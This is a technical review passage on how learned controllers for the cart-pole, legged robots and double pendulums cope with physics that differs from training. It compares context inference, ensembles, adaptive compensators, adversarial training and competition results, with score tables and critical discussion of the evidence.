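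loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ log f̂(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ,z) + β log f̂_back(sᵢ|sᵢ₊₁,aᵢ,z) ].

The sum runs over the next n transitions, with n again 5 or 10, and β lies between 0.25 and 1. The encoder never receives the true constants, but the same z is used to predict all n transitions, so training favours information that stays constant between steps, such as the length of the pole. Lee and colleagues added the backward model to keep z from fitting only the forward predictions that occur in training. In the extreme half-cheetah test, the full loss did better than versions without the backward model or the later transitions.

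The cart-pole models below all trained on the same varied pushes and lengths. The scores are mean returns out of 200, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Training physics | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 177 | 125 | 106 |
| Single network with past transitions as extra inputs | 177 | 132 | 107 |
| Single network with CaDM | 186 | 154 | 119 |
| Ensemble (PETS) | 194 | 171 | 143 |
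| Ensemble with CaDM | 196 | 187 | 149 |

Using an ensemble instead of a single network adds 47 points in the moderate test, and context adds another 16. In the extreme test, context adds only about 6 points. The standard deviation between runs there is around 25, so five runs are too few to tell whether context helps.

Identification should be easy in this test, because one push of an upright pole is enough to distinguish the strength of the push from the pole's length. Yet the ensemble with context loses 47 points between the training physics and the extreme test. Model-free policies scored above 180 on the extreme poles, so those poles can be balanced. The forward model is a more likely cause of the loss, because it never trained on a push of 2 N or a length of 0.15 and has to extrapolate even if the context is perfect. The planner, which tries 1,000 random sequences of 30 pushes, may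 also contribute.

Context made a much bigger difference on some of the larger robots:

| Task | Ensemble: training / moderate / extreme | Ensemble with CaDM: training / moderate / extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,347 / 2,020 / 1,422 | 8,264 / 7,087 / 4,662 |
| Ant | 1,183 / 1,075 / 857 | 2,848 / 2,121 / 1,201 |
| Slim humanoid | 1,340 / 759 / 810 | 1,372 / 904 / 815 |
| Pendulum | −577 / −986 / −1,221 | −537 / −706 / −1,098 |

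Adding context raised the half-cheetah's moderate score from 46% of its training score to 86%, which is good evidence that context helps with changed masses and damping. On the ant, the same ratio fell from 91% to 74%. All the ant's scores rose, but the training score rose most. Since the training physics varied too, context can improve control there without making it more robust to unseen constants. How much context can help also depends on how much room the test leaves for better prediction, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure.

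An experiment with wider training ranges gives better evidence that the model uses its context. On the cart-pole, a single network with CaDM did better on unseen settings as the training range grew, while a single network without it did not improve. The network without CaDM has to give the same prediction for every pole that could be in a given state. A wider range makes that prediction a worse compromise, but it also gives a model with context more examples of how different poles move. Lee and colleagues report this comparison only for single networks, so it's unclear whether an ensemble without context would also stop improving.

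### Adapting the weights instead

Lee and colleagues tested GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner, 2019), which updates its weights by gradient steps during the test. Its training prepares the weights so that a few steps on the last 16 transitions improve the next predictions. A related method, ReBAL, updates the hidden state of a recurrent network and keeps the weights fixed. On the cart-pole, GrBAL scored 118 under the training physics, 88 in the moderate test and 82 in the extreme one. ReBAL scored 106, 48 and 54.

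These results are weak evidence against adaptation by gradient steps. Both methods already scored far below a single plain network under the training physics, so their low test scores may come from poor learning or tuning. On the half-cheetah under the training physics, GrBAL scored 117 and the plain network scored 1,561.

### Specialised prediction heads

In the same year, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, combined context with a set of specialised models. Each network has a shared body and three output layers, called heads, which all predict the next state. For every group of ten transitions from the same episode, the program computes each head's average loss and trains only the head with the lowest:

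loss = min_h (1/10) Σᵢ L_h(sᵢ₊₁).

A head that happens to predict heavy robots slightly better gets more of their data, which further improves its predictions for them. Similar systems end up with the same head without anyone labelling them. During the first three of ten training rounds, all the heads train on all the data, so that each predicts reasonably well before specialising.

While the robot runs, the planner uses only the head with the smallest squared error over the last ten transitions. Ensemble path integral control instead reweights its members, so every member keeps some influence. Using a single head avoids planning for an average robot, and on the half-cheetah it worked much better than planning with the average of the heads.

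One test was cart-pole swing-up, with the cart and pole masses multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in training and by 0.1, 0.15, 2.75 and 3.0 in testing. The method beat every model-based alternative on this task and five others. On the half-cheetah, with the same mass factors, its average score was 19,280, compared with 2,224 for PETS. These averages come from three training runs and can't be compared with the CaDM scores above, because the masses differ.

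Seo and colleagues also found that CaDM did not consistently beat PETS in their tests, which they attribute to the small number of training systems. An encoder that has seen only four masses may learn to recognise those four instead of learning how mass affects motion. Specialised heads suit such a small set, but they still benefit from context. Removing the context lowered the half-cheetah scores sharply, though they stayed above those of PETS. Three heads also worked better than four or more, because extra heads split the data from similar robots and left less for each head to train on.

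### World models outside their training range

More recent methods infer context inside world models, which compress observations such as camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a context encoder to DreamerV3, which trains a policy on motion simulated inside its world model. The resulting method, DALI, trains the encoder to help predict the next observation.

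They trained on a range of physical constants and tested beyond it. In the ball-in-cup task, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training and reached as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 in testing. String length ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and reached as low as 0.03 and as high as 0.6 in testing. For the walker, they varied gravity and motor strength. The table shows scores outside the training range, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers two versions of DreamerV3 that receive the true constants.

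| Task and input | DreamerV3 without context | DALI | DreamerV3 with true constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup, measured state | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.23 and 0.28 |
| Ball-in-cup, camera images | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 and 0.24 |
| Walker, measured state | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 and 0.75 |

DALI nearly doubled the ball-in-cup scores, but most of the performance was still lost, since every method scored above 0.9 within the training range. The scores average only the middle half of the results, so they leave out the worst quarter, which matters most for a machine that must not fail. The table reports a different version of DALI for each of the two tasks, and choosing the better one for each makes the gains look slightly larger.

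Surprisingly, the inferred context did better than the true constants in all three rows. Röder and colleagues suggest that networks given the constants overfit to the training values. Like the extreme cart-pole test, this result suggests that extrapolation is the harder problem. A network that has never trained with a gravity of 19.6 may respond badly to that value even though it is correct. On the walker with camera images, however, one version with the true constants scored slightly higher than DALI (0.78 against 0.76).

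Changing one number in DALI's context vector made the simulated ball swing faster and on a shorter string, so the encoder had merged gravity and length. This is natural because the period of a small swing depends only on their ratio.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, gave an image-based world model a much longer record of up to 256 transitions, collected with random actions before the task began. The model's weights stay fixed, and an attention mechanism selects the transitions relevant to each new prediction. In one task, the controller steers a point mass whose motor multiplies every command by an unknown gain. Training used gains of −3, −2, 2 and 3, where a negative gain reverses the push, as in the earlier example of swapped motor wires. At the unseen gain of −4, using this record raised the success rate from 22% to 48%, and at +4 from 10% to 53%.

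In their grid-world tests, a record from the wrong system was worse than no record. On unseen pairs of movement rules, the model predicted 32% of next states correctly without a record, 69% with a matching record, and 22% with a record from other rules. The share of successful runs was 8% without a record, 42% with the matching one, and 2% with the wrong one. A robot that picks up a load would be using the wrong record if it kept its old one. The model also ignores the order of the transitions, so adding new ones doesn't indicate which are out of date.

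Better average predictions can hide failures in particular states. In one grid world where certain rows block sideways movement, overall accuracy rose from 67% to 87% with 256 transitions, but accuracy on the blocked moves fell from 53% to 0.4% because the model usually predicted that the agent would pass through. Similarly, a context for a cart-pole could improve predictions near upright but worsen them at the angle where the pole can barely be caught.

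More training doesn't reliably fix this. Yan and colleagues compared world models trained with increasing amounts of computation. In the grid world, context still improved accuracy by close to its peak amount in the model trained with the most computation, but the increase in success rate from context had dropped from 46 percentage points to 27. Neither they nor Röder and colleagues tested a cart-pole.

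### An explicit belief over the constants

If an engineer knows the equations of motion, the controller doesn't need to learn how mass affects the motion. It only has to find the value of the mass, and the equations remain valid for masses it has never encountered. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the path integral planner described earlier. It represents the controller's estimate as a set of particles, each a complete set of constants ξᵢ.

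After every transition, the particles move according to

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + ε (1/N) Σⱼ [ κ(ξⱼ, ξᵢ) ∇ log p(ξⱼ) + ∇κ(ξⱼ, ξᵢ) ].

Here ε is a step size, p combines the previous belief with the likelihood of the new transition, and κ is a function that shrinks as two particles get further apart. Both gradients are with respect to ξⱼ. The first term moves particles towards constants that fit the motion, and the second pushes neighbours apart. This method, called Stein variational gradient descent, gives all particles equal weight, so unlike reweighting, it can't leave most of them with almost no weight.

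The planner then checks each plan for safety using conformal prediction. It draws ten sets of constants from the belief, simulates the plan with each, and records how close the system comes to a forbidden region. The plan passes if all ten simulations stay safe. If the real constants are like an eleventh draw from the same belief, each of the eleven is equally likely to bring the system closest to the forbidden region, so the chance that the real system fails while all ten simulations stay safe is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

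This guarantee depends on the belief being right, as Vahs and colleagues acknowledge. The algorithm also uses the same ten samples to search for a plan and to test it, so a plan can pass because it happens to suit those ten. The symmetry argument requires fresh samples for the final check.

Alongside the main plan, the planner keeps a backup plan that only maximises the safety margin. If the main plan fails the check, the controller takes the first action of the backup. In a quadrotor simulation where obstacles became visible only within 40 cm, the backup raised the number of safe runs from 86 to 95 out of 100.

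The cart-pole test required the cart to stop at the origin with the pole upright, without either the cart or the pole crossing past it. The masses of the cart and pole varied by up to 10%, and the quadrotor's mass and inertia varied by up to 50%. The table gives the tracking error and the number of safe runs out of 100.

| Controller | Cart-pole error | Cart-pole safe runs | Quadrotor error | Quadrotor safe runs |
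|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.56 | 100 | 0.15 | 100 |
| Nominal constants | 1.37 | 64 | 0.16 | 10 |
| Full range, never narrowed | 5.57 | 100 | 0.41 | 74 |
| Learned correction, updated after each run | 0.73 | 100 | 0.38 | 78 |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI | 0.59 | 100 | 0.17 | 100 |

The controller in the third row relies on coverage alone. It kept the cart-pole safe, but with ten times the oracle's error, and it failed on the quadrotor in a quarter of the runs. Narrowing the range during the run recovered nearly all of the oracle's performance on both systems. This is the clearest evidence here that identification improves on coverage alone.

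The cart-pole result covers only a small shift, though, with pole masses between 0.09 and 0.11, whereas other tests included hundredfold changes. The nominal controller probably failed so often because the target lies at the edge of the forbidden region, where a slight overshoot counts as a failure. The simulated system also obeyed the planner's equations exactly, yet the estimates of the cart-pole's masses were only 91% accurate, compared with 99.5% for the quadrotor, probably because an upright pole gives little evidence of its mass.

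In a hardware test, a 41-gram drone carried a 23-gram load on a cable of unknown length around three obstacles without a collision. The controller initially estimated the cable's length at 0.3 to 0.9 metres, and the true length was 0.52 metres. After one lap, the drone began to fly under one obstacle. After two laps, it began to fly over another, because the estimated length was by then short enough for the load to clear it.

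This only worked when the equations included damping. When the model's damping was set to zero, the real load swung less than predicted, so the estimator overestimated the cable length and the drone never took the shortcuts. An estimator can only correct errors by changing the constants it estimates, so an effect missing from the equations leads to a wrong mass or length. Here the error made the drone's flight overcautious, but underestimating the cable length could have caused a collision.

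### Cancelling the error without identifying it

A controller can also correct the motion without identifying what changed. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds a compensator to a finished policy. The compensator uses the nominal equations to predict the motion over the next 0.002 seconds and compares the prediction with the measured state. Dividing the error by the time step gives roughly the acceleration missing from the nominal equations. The compensator converts this into an equivalent force on the cart, smooths it with a filter, and subtracts it from the policy's command.

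On its own, the feedback rule with k = 15 drops a pole with m = 1. Ideal compensation makes this heavier pole respond like the nominal one, without the controller estimating the mass. It raises the cart's push from 15 to about 25 newtons per radian of tilt, which is more than the 19.6 needed to balance the pole.

The cart's single motor limits what the compensator can cancel. In Gym's equations, the pole obeys

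(4/3) l θ̈ = g sin θ − ẍ cos θ,

which contains its length but neither the masses nor the push. A change in either mass therefore affects the pole only through the cart, exactly as a different push would, and an additional force can cancel it. A change in length alters this equation itself. With l = 1.5, the cart needs three times the push to swing the pole as fast as the nominal one, but the cart then also accelerates three times as fast. The force can correct the pole or the cart, but not both. Control engineers call such an error an unmatched disturbance.

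Cheng and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole swing-up, with a policy from PILCO, an older method that learns a Gaussian-process model from very little data. Unlike the context methods above, PILCO trained on a single nominal system, with a 0.5 kg cart and a 0.5 kg pole 0.6 metres long. With the compensator, the policy consistently succeeded when the cart weighed 3 kg, six times as much as in training, and when the pole was 0.2 metres long. The result with the shorter pole shows that a good policy can tolerate some error that the compensator can't remove.

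They then changed both masses and the length in ten random combinations, with masses from 0.1 to 5 kg and lengths from 0.3 to 1 metre. The compensated policy succeeded in eight and did much better than PILCO alone. Cheng and colleagues attribute the two failures to large changes in pole mass, which they describe as unmatched. But the equation above implies that a change in mass can be cancelled for a uniform pole on a frictionless hinge. If their simulated pole is like this, the failures are more likely due to a shortage of force or the delay in the filter. For example, a pole of mass 10 needs 34 N to respond as the nominal pole does to a 10 N command.

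The compensator's predictions came from the known equations with nominal constants, although PILCO had learned its own model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learned ensemble could supply those predictions. Cheng and colleagues allow for a learned nominal model if the force enters it linearly, but the compensator would then also treat the model's own errors as disturbances. The method also assumes that the direction of the motor's push is known, so it would fail if the motor's wires were swapped. It can't work on the standard cart-pole either, because the size of the push is fixed there.

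The compensator did work on a real two-link arm with a motor at only one joint. The task was to swing the arm up and balance it, in some settings with a weakened motor, added weights, or a rubber band pulling on the arm. PILCO alone succeeded in two of six settings, and with the compensator it succeeded in all six. A policy trained by domain randomisation failed only in the hardest setting, with half the motor strength and 450 grams of added weight, and adding the compensator fixed that failure too. Coverage and correction can therefore work together. The table of results lists only success or failure for each setting, not success rates.

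### Falling before the evidence is in

Cheng and colleagues argue that a method that first has to collect data will most likely fail in the meantime. How serious this is depends on how much data it needs:

| Method | Transitions used | Time on a cart-pole with 0.02 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| L1 compensator | 1 at a time | 0.002 s, with its own faster sampling |
| Parameter-Robust MPPI | Updates after each one | 0.02 s for the first update |
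| CaDM | 5 or 10 | 0.1–0.2 s |
| Specialised heads | 10 | 0.2 s |
| *Scaling to Adapt* | Up to 256 | 5.1 s |

If a controller's left and right pushes cancel out while it collects ten transitions from a pole of mass 10, a fall becomes unavoidable from about half of the balancing task's starting states before it finishes. The motor can't recover this pole once θ + θ̇/√a exceeds 5.3°, and that sum grows almost fourfold in the 0.2 seconds the collection takes. Collecting 256 transitions with random pushes isn't feasible in one run even with the nominal pole, which typically falls after about 20 steps. A simulation can restart the pole a dozen times to collect them all, but that isn't an option for a machine that must not fall.

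The controller can reduce this risk by planning for the whole range of poles at first and narrowing that range as evidence arrives, as Parameter-Robust MPPI does. If the initial range includes heavy poles, the controller accounts for them from its first pushes. A context model has no comparable built-in safeguard, because it predicts from a single vector even when the record is still too short to identify the pole.

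Successful balancing causes the opposite problem, because a pole that stands nearly still gives hardly any new evidence. A window of ten transitions covers only 0.2 seconds, so it soon drops what earlier pushes revealed and can hold little useful information when a sudden gust hits. An explicit belief keeps the earlier evidence, but this slows adaptation if the load changes during the run, because the particles have gathered around the old mass and first have to move to the new one.

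## Do model-based controllers withstand changed physics better than model-free ones, in simulation and on hardware?

If the pole changes after training, it isn't obvious whether a model-free policy or a controller with a learned model will cope better. One argument for the model is that it is easier to correct. If an engineer or a program updates it for a heavier pole, every action the planner chooses is corrected too, whereas a policy stores its responses directly and would have to relearn them. In a zero-shot test without identification, however, the model stays wrong, and the planner still relies on its predictions for dozens of steps ahead.

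A policy makes no predictions, and some policies work for a very wide range of poles. Suppose the cart pushes right at full force whenever θ + cθ̇ is positive and left whenever it is negative, with c = 0.25 s. If the cart can switch fast enough, the pole soon reaches the line θ + cθ̇ = 0 and stays on it. There

θ̇ = −θ/c,

so the tilt halves every 0.17 s. Neither the mass nor the length of the pole appears in this equation. They only determine how large a tilt the push can correct.

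A planner can do worse in the same situation. The most extreme cart-pole test of Lee and colleagues includes a push of 2 N, which can hold a pole of the nominal mass at a tilt of up to 10.5°. A model trained on pushes of 5 N or more predicts a limit of at least 25°. The reward is the same at every angle below the cut-off, so pushing early adds little to the reward the planner predicts, whereas the switching rule pushes at once.

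### PPO and learned models on six tasks

Lee and colleagues also trained PPO on the same varied physics as their dynamics models. One version received only the current state, and another also received the context vector from CaDM, their model that infers the physics from recent transitions. The table compares both with the best model-based method on each task. Each cell gives the mean return under the training physics, in the moderate test and in the extreme test.

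| Task | PPO | PPO with context | Best model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 / 199 / 188 | 200 / 198 / 193 | 196 / 187 / 149 |
| Pendulum | −945 / −1,113 / −1,357 | −199 / −280 / −426 | −415 / −594 / −968 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,043 / 808 / 574 | 2,652 / 1,224 / 1,021 | 8,264 / 7,087 / 4,662 |
| Half-cheetah with a disabled motor | 2,060 / 1,224 / 782 | 2,357 / 1,454 / 1,025 | 3,295 / 2,619 / 1,294 |
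| Ant | 212 / 149 / 117 | 269 / 229 / 199 | 2,848 / 2,121 / 1,201 |
| Slim humanoid | 7,686 / 3,761 / 2,752 | 10,455 / 4,976 / 3,015 | 1,758 / 1,229 / 1,488 |

Neither model-based nor model-free methods were better overall. Plain PPO, which is model-free, beat every model-based method on the cart-pole, but learned models did far better than PPO on the half-cheetah and the ant. PPO with context led on three of the six tasks and trailed on the other three.

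The slim humanoid provides little evidence about the effect of changed physics, because the model-based controllers were already failing under the physics they had trained on. Its reward includes 5 points for every step with the torso at standing height, so a humanoid that just stood through the 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000.

On the half-cheetah, most of the plain ensemble's lead over plain PPO also existed before the test. In the moderate test, PPO kept 40% of its training score and the ensemble kept 46%, a small difference given how much PPO's five runs varied. Adding context raised the ensemble's share to 86% but PPO's only to 46%. On the cart-pole, plain PPO kept a larger share than the plain ensemble, over 99% compared with 88%.

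PPO trained on far more data than the model-based methods. They had 200 episodes, which is at most 40,000 time steps on the cart-pole and 200,000 on the larger robots. PPO had 500,000 steps on the cart-pole and 5 million on every other task, or between 12 and 125 times as many. With equal data, PPO's lead on the cart-pole might disappear. The planner's win on the half-cheetah is more impressive because it used a twenty-fifth of PPO's data. However, the planners had the advantage of being given the reward function, which PPO had to learn from experience.

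All these controllers trained on varied physics, so PPO's 188 points on the extreme cart-poles come from a form of domain randomisation, and we can't infer from them how PPO would do after training on a single pole. The student tests of PETS that included such training found no advantage for learned dynamics, though they used a weak planner. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that model-free policies also do poorly when the robot's mass differs between training and deployment, and that the algorithm with the best training score is often the wrong choice for changed conditions.

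### Training at one mass against an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard model-free example of training at one mass and testing at others. The method trains two policies in the same simulator. The first controls the robot, and the second, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the first policy's reward. Training alternates between them, improving one with trust region policy optimisation while the other stays fixed.

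The method treats a difference in physics as an extra force. If a pole gains 1 kg, its weight increases by 9.8 N, which acts at its centre. On the cart-pole, the adversary pushes at this point, in any direction in the plane, so the limit on its force determines roughly how much added mass the training can imitate. EPOpt requires the experimenter to list the constants to vary, whereas here the experimenter only chooses where the adversary may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues warn that too strong an adversary makes learning unstable and, in the extreme, can always prevent success.

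The adversary learned sensible attacks. When the cart stood still with a tilted pole, the adversary increased the tilt. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further or drop the pole.

All training used the standard masses of the Gym simulator. The returns below are those of the best policies on the unchanged robots.

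| Task | Training mass | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4.89 (pole) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 6.36 (torso) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Hopper | 3.53 (torso) | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 3.53 (torso) | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass and plotted the resulting reward. The adversarially trained policies kept more of their reward on all four tasks. They also did better when the friction changed and, on the hopper and half-cheetah, under most combinations of changed mass and friction. Adversarial training barely reduced reward on the original robots.

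These results come from 50 trained policies per task instead of the usual five, so they are fairly solid evidence that a policy's tolerance depends on how it was trained. The experiments included no learned dynamics model, so they don't compare policies with planners. The ordinary half-cheetah score of 5,093 suggests that PPO was a weak baseline in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, where it reached only 2,043 under the training physics. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because 5,093 is the best policy's return at a single mass.

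### Scoring robustness on a double pendulum

Simulated comparisons usually leave out the friction and delays of real machines. Since 2023, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Chalmers University of Technology have run a competition that includes them, called AI Olympics with RealAIGym. Controllers must swing up and then balance a double pendulum with one working motor. The pendulum is called an acrobot when that motor is at the elbow and a pendubot when it is at the shoulder.

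The model-based method MC-PILCO won the first competition against two model-free teams, according to its developers' talk *AI Olympics with RealAIGym* (2023). Like PILCO, it fits a Gaussian process to recorded motion and trains a policy on the model's predictions, but it predicts by simulating many particles. The trained policy runs without planning.

The organisers and finalists describe the second competition in a joint report (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*). In simulation, each controller received a robustness score

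S_r = (c_m + c_v + c_τ + c_r + c_d + c_p)/6.

Each term is the share of successful swing-ups under one kind of difficulty. For c_m, the organisers changed the model parameters one at a time, testing 21 values of each, while the controller kept using the original values. This is a zero-shot sweep like those described earlier. The other terms cover noisy velocity measurements (c_v), noisy torque (c_τ), a slow motor response (c_r), delayed measurements (c_d) and random pushes (c_p). Inaccurate physics therefore makes up only a sixth of the score.

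A second score rated the quality of the swing-up:

S_p = c_succ [1 − (1/5) Σ tanh(wᵢcᵢ)].

Here c_succ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The five costs cᵢ are the time, energy, torque, jerkiness of the torque, and velocity, with weights wᵢ. On the real pendulum, each controller had ten trials of ten seconds with unknown disturbances, and its final score was the average S_p.

MC-PILCO's three opponents in the final were model-free. AR-EAPO builds on PPO and rewards varied actions along with good long-run performance. HistorySAC extends soft actor-critic with a context from the current and eleven previous velocity measurements. EvolSAC trains with soft actor-critic and then uses an evolutionary search to improve the competition score directly.

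| Machine and controller | Simulated robustness | Real swing-ups | Real average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Acrobot, AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.34 |
| Acrobot, HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Acrobot, EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 |
| Pendubot, MC-PILCO | 0.61 | 10 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Pendubot, AR-EAPO | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Pendubot, HistorySAC | 0.77 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
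| Pendubot, EvolSAC | 0.79 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |

MC-PILCO had the lowest robustness in simulation on both machines, and on the acrobot it then won on hardware.

### Why the order changed on the real machine

MC-PILCO could be retrained in the hardware phase but not in the simulation phase. Turcato, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2024), in *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they tuned their simulated controller for the nominal system only. It was sensitive to changed parameters and delays because its training data contained neither. For the real pendulum, they trained on recordings of it, which captured effects missing from the simple equations. They also simulated random disturbances during policy training.

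The hardware result therefore supports the argument that a model is easy to correct, but not that a learned model tolerates unseen physics. The other teams could also tune their controllers on site, except for EvolSAC's team, which couldn't attend, so EvolSAC's trials came closest to a zero-shot transfer. On the pendubot, EvolSAC scored 0.79 for robustness in simulation but managed only two swing-ups in ten on the real machine, so simulated sweeps evidently can miss differences that matter on hardware.

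Ten trials are also too few to separate the two leading controllers. A controller that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all ten about 11% of the time. When AR-EAPO swung up the acrobot, it averaged about 0.43, better than MC-PILCO's 0.36. MC-PILCO won the acrobot track and AR-EAPO won the pendubot track, although the MC-PILCO team later wrote that their method had won both of the first two competitions.

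The low simulated scores don't mean that every controller with a model is fragile. Turcato and colleagues list other entries that use the nominal equations:

| Controller | Pendubot robustness | Acrobot robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Time-varying LQR | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| MPC with iterative LQR | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Iterative LQR with fixed feedback gains | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The feedback rule and the planned path can matter more than whether a controller has a model. Time-varying LQR and the controller in the last row both compute a swing-up in advance and correct deviations from it with linear feedback, yet their scores differ by a factor of three or more.

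A controller that tolerates changed physical constants may still do poorly in unfamiliar states. Time-varying LQR had coped better than MC-PILCO with wrong parameters, but it did much worse when the third competition, in 2025, reset the simulated pendulum to random positions, away from the controller's planned path. Turcato, Calì and colleagues (2025), in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that MC-PILCO scored 0.47 on the pendubot, against 0.09 for time-varying LQR.

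Cheng and colleagues made a closer comparison, without retraining, on a different two-link arm. A policy trained by domain randomisation did better than PILCO alone, but the policy had trained on many arms, so the result again reflects what the training covered.

### Planning with measured constants

Recent competition entries have used MPC with equations of motion instead of a learned Gaussian process. Burchard and Stark's *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025) describes such a controller for the third competition and reports that it handled disturbances reliably. According to DFKI's *Benchmarking Global Swing-Up Policies on CloudPendulum Hardware* (2026), another such controller won the fourth competition, in which teams controlled real pendulums over the internet.

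Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026) describe the winning controller in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*. They measured the pendulum's constants on the hardware, and the controller replanned about 400 times a second on the pendubot and 240 on the acrobot. In ten 60-second runs without disturbances, both machines swung up every time. With random torque disturbances, the pendubot still succeeded in all ten runs and the acrobot in seven. The acrobot needed a small extra torque at its passive joint to overcome friction.

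These runs test recovery from pushes under constants the team had just measured. Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis note that the constants may differ between the development and evaluation machines, and plan to estimate them during operation.

A competing entry suggests how much such differences could matter. In *System Identification and acados-Based NMPC for Swing-Up Control*, Li, Konkala and colleagues (2026) fitted twelve constants to recordings from pendulum 203. The organisers then tested the controller on four pendulums of the same type, running four disturbed 300-second trials for each machine and motor position. The scores are the average number of seconds upright.

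| Pendulum | Acrobot | Pendubot |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0 | 66 |
| 202 | 150 | 88 |
| 203 | 148 | 104 |
| 204 | 0 | 64 |

The acrobot failed in all eight trials on two of the pendulums, and the pendubot did best on the pendulum that supplied the data. A model that fits one pendulum but not the others would explain these results, but Li and colleagues can't confirm this because the organisers' files don't record which model each pendulum was running. All these runs used a friction-compensating torque that the official rules prohibit.

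Li and colleagues measured prediction errors that grew over a plan. On held-out recordings, the median one-step angle error was 0.11°, but after 0.4 seconds one prediction in twenty was off by more than 12°. In four pendubot runs without the extra torque, the machine left its planned path within 0.35 seconds even though the median one-step error was only 0.065°, so a small one-step error was not enough for good control. The researchers leave open whether the cause was accumulated prediction error, state estimation or a path that the motor could not follow.

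### A learned model that informs a walking policy

A dynamics model can also help a policy without choosing actions. In *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used one to describe the physics of Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained the model in simulation on 44 terrains and 350 robot settings, which varied the payload, centre of mass, joint stiffness, delay and torque limits.

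The model has one context vector for the terrain and another for the robot. From one training task to the next, either the terrain or the robot changes, and the program updates only the matching vector. The model can therefore combine a terrain context from one recording with a robot context from another. Reinforcement learning then trains a walking policy that takes both vectors as extra inputs. Kim and colleagues compared this policy with one that receives a single mixed context and one that receives no context.

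Each entry in the table is the share of 2,000 simulated runs that succeeded. The robots in the first two rows climbed the steepest stairs used in training.

| Condition | Separate contexts | Mixed context | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 95% | 95% | 79% |
| Payload of 5–6 kg and much weaker joints | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 14% | 7% | 10% |

Context helped most when the robot had changed, but even the best policy failed in 70% of those runs. On unfamiliar terrain, the mixed context did worse than no context.

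Kim and colleagues reduced the real robot's joint stiffness from 20 to 16, added 1.5 kg and had it climb 17 cm stairs. The policy with separate contexts took its robot context from 20 seconds of real walking on flat ground and its terrain context from simulated stairs. It succeeded in four of five attempts, compared with two of five for the policy without context. The policy with a mixed context failed all ten of its attempts, five with the simulated stair recording and five with the real flat-ground recording.

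With five attempts per policy, the lead over the policy without context is only suggestive. A policy with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in at least four of five attempts about 9% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about heavy loads, because the 1.5 kg load was well within the training range, which included payloads of up to 4 kg. Only the weaker joints took the robot outside its training range.
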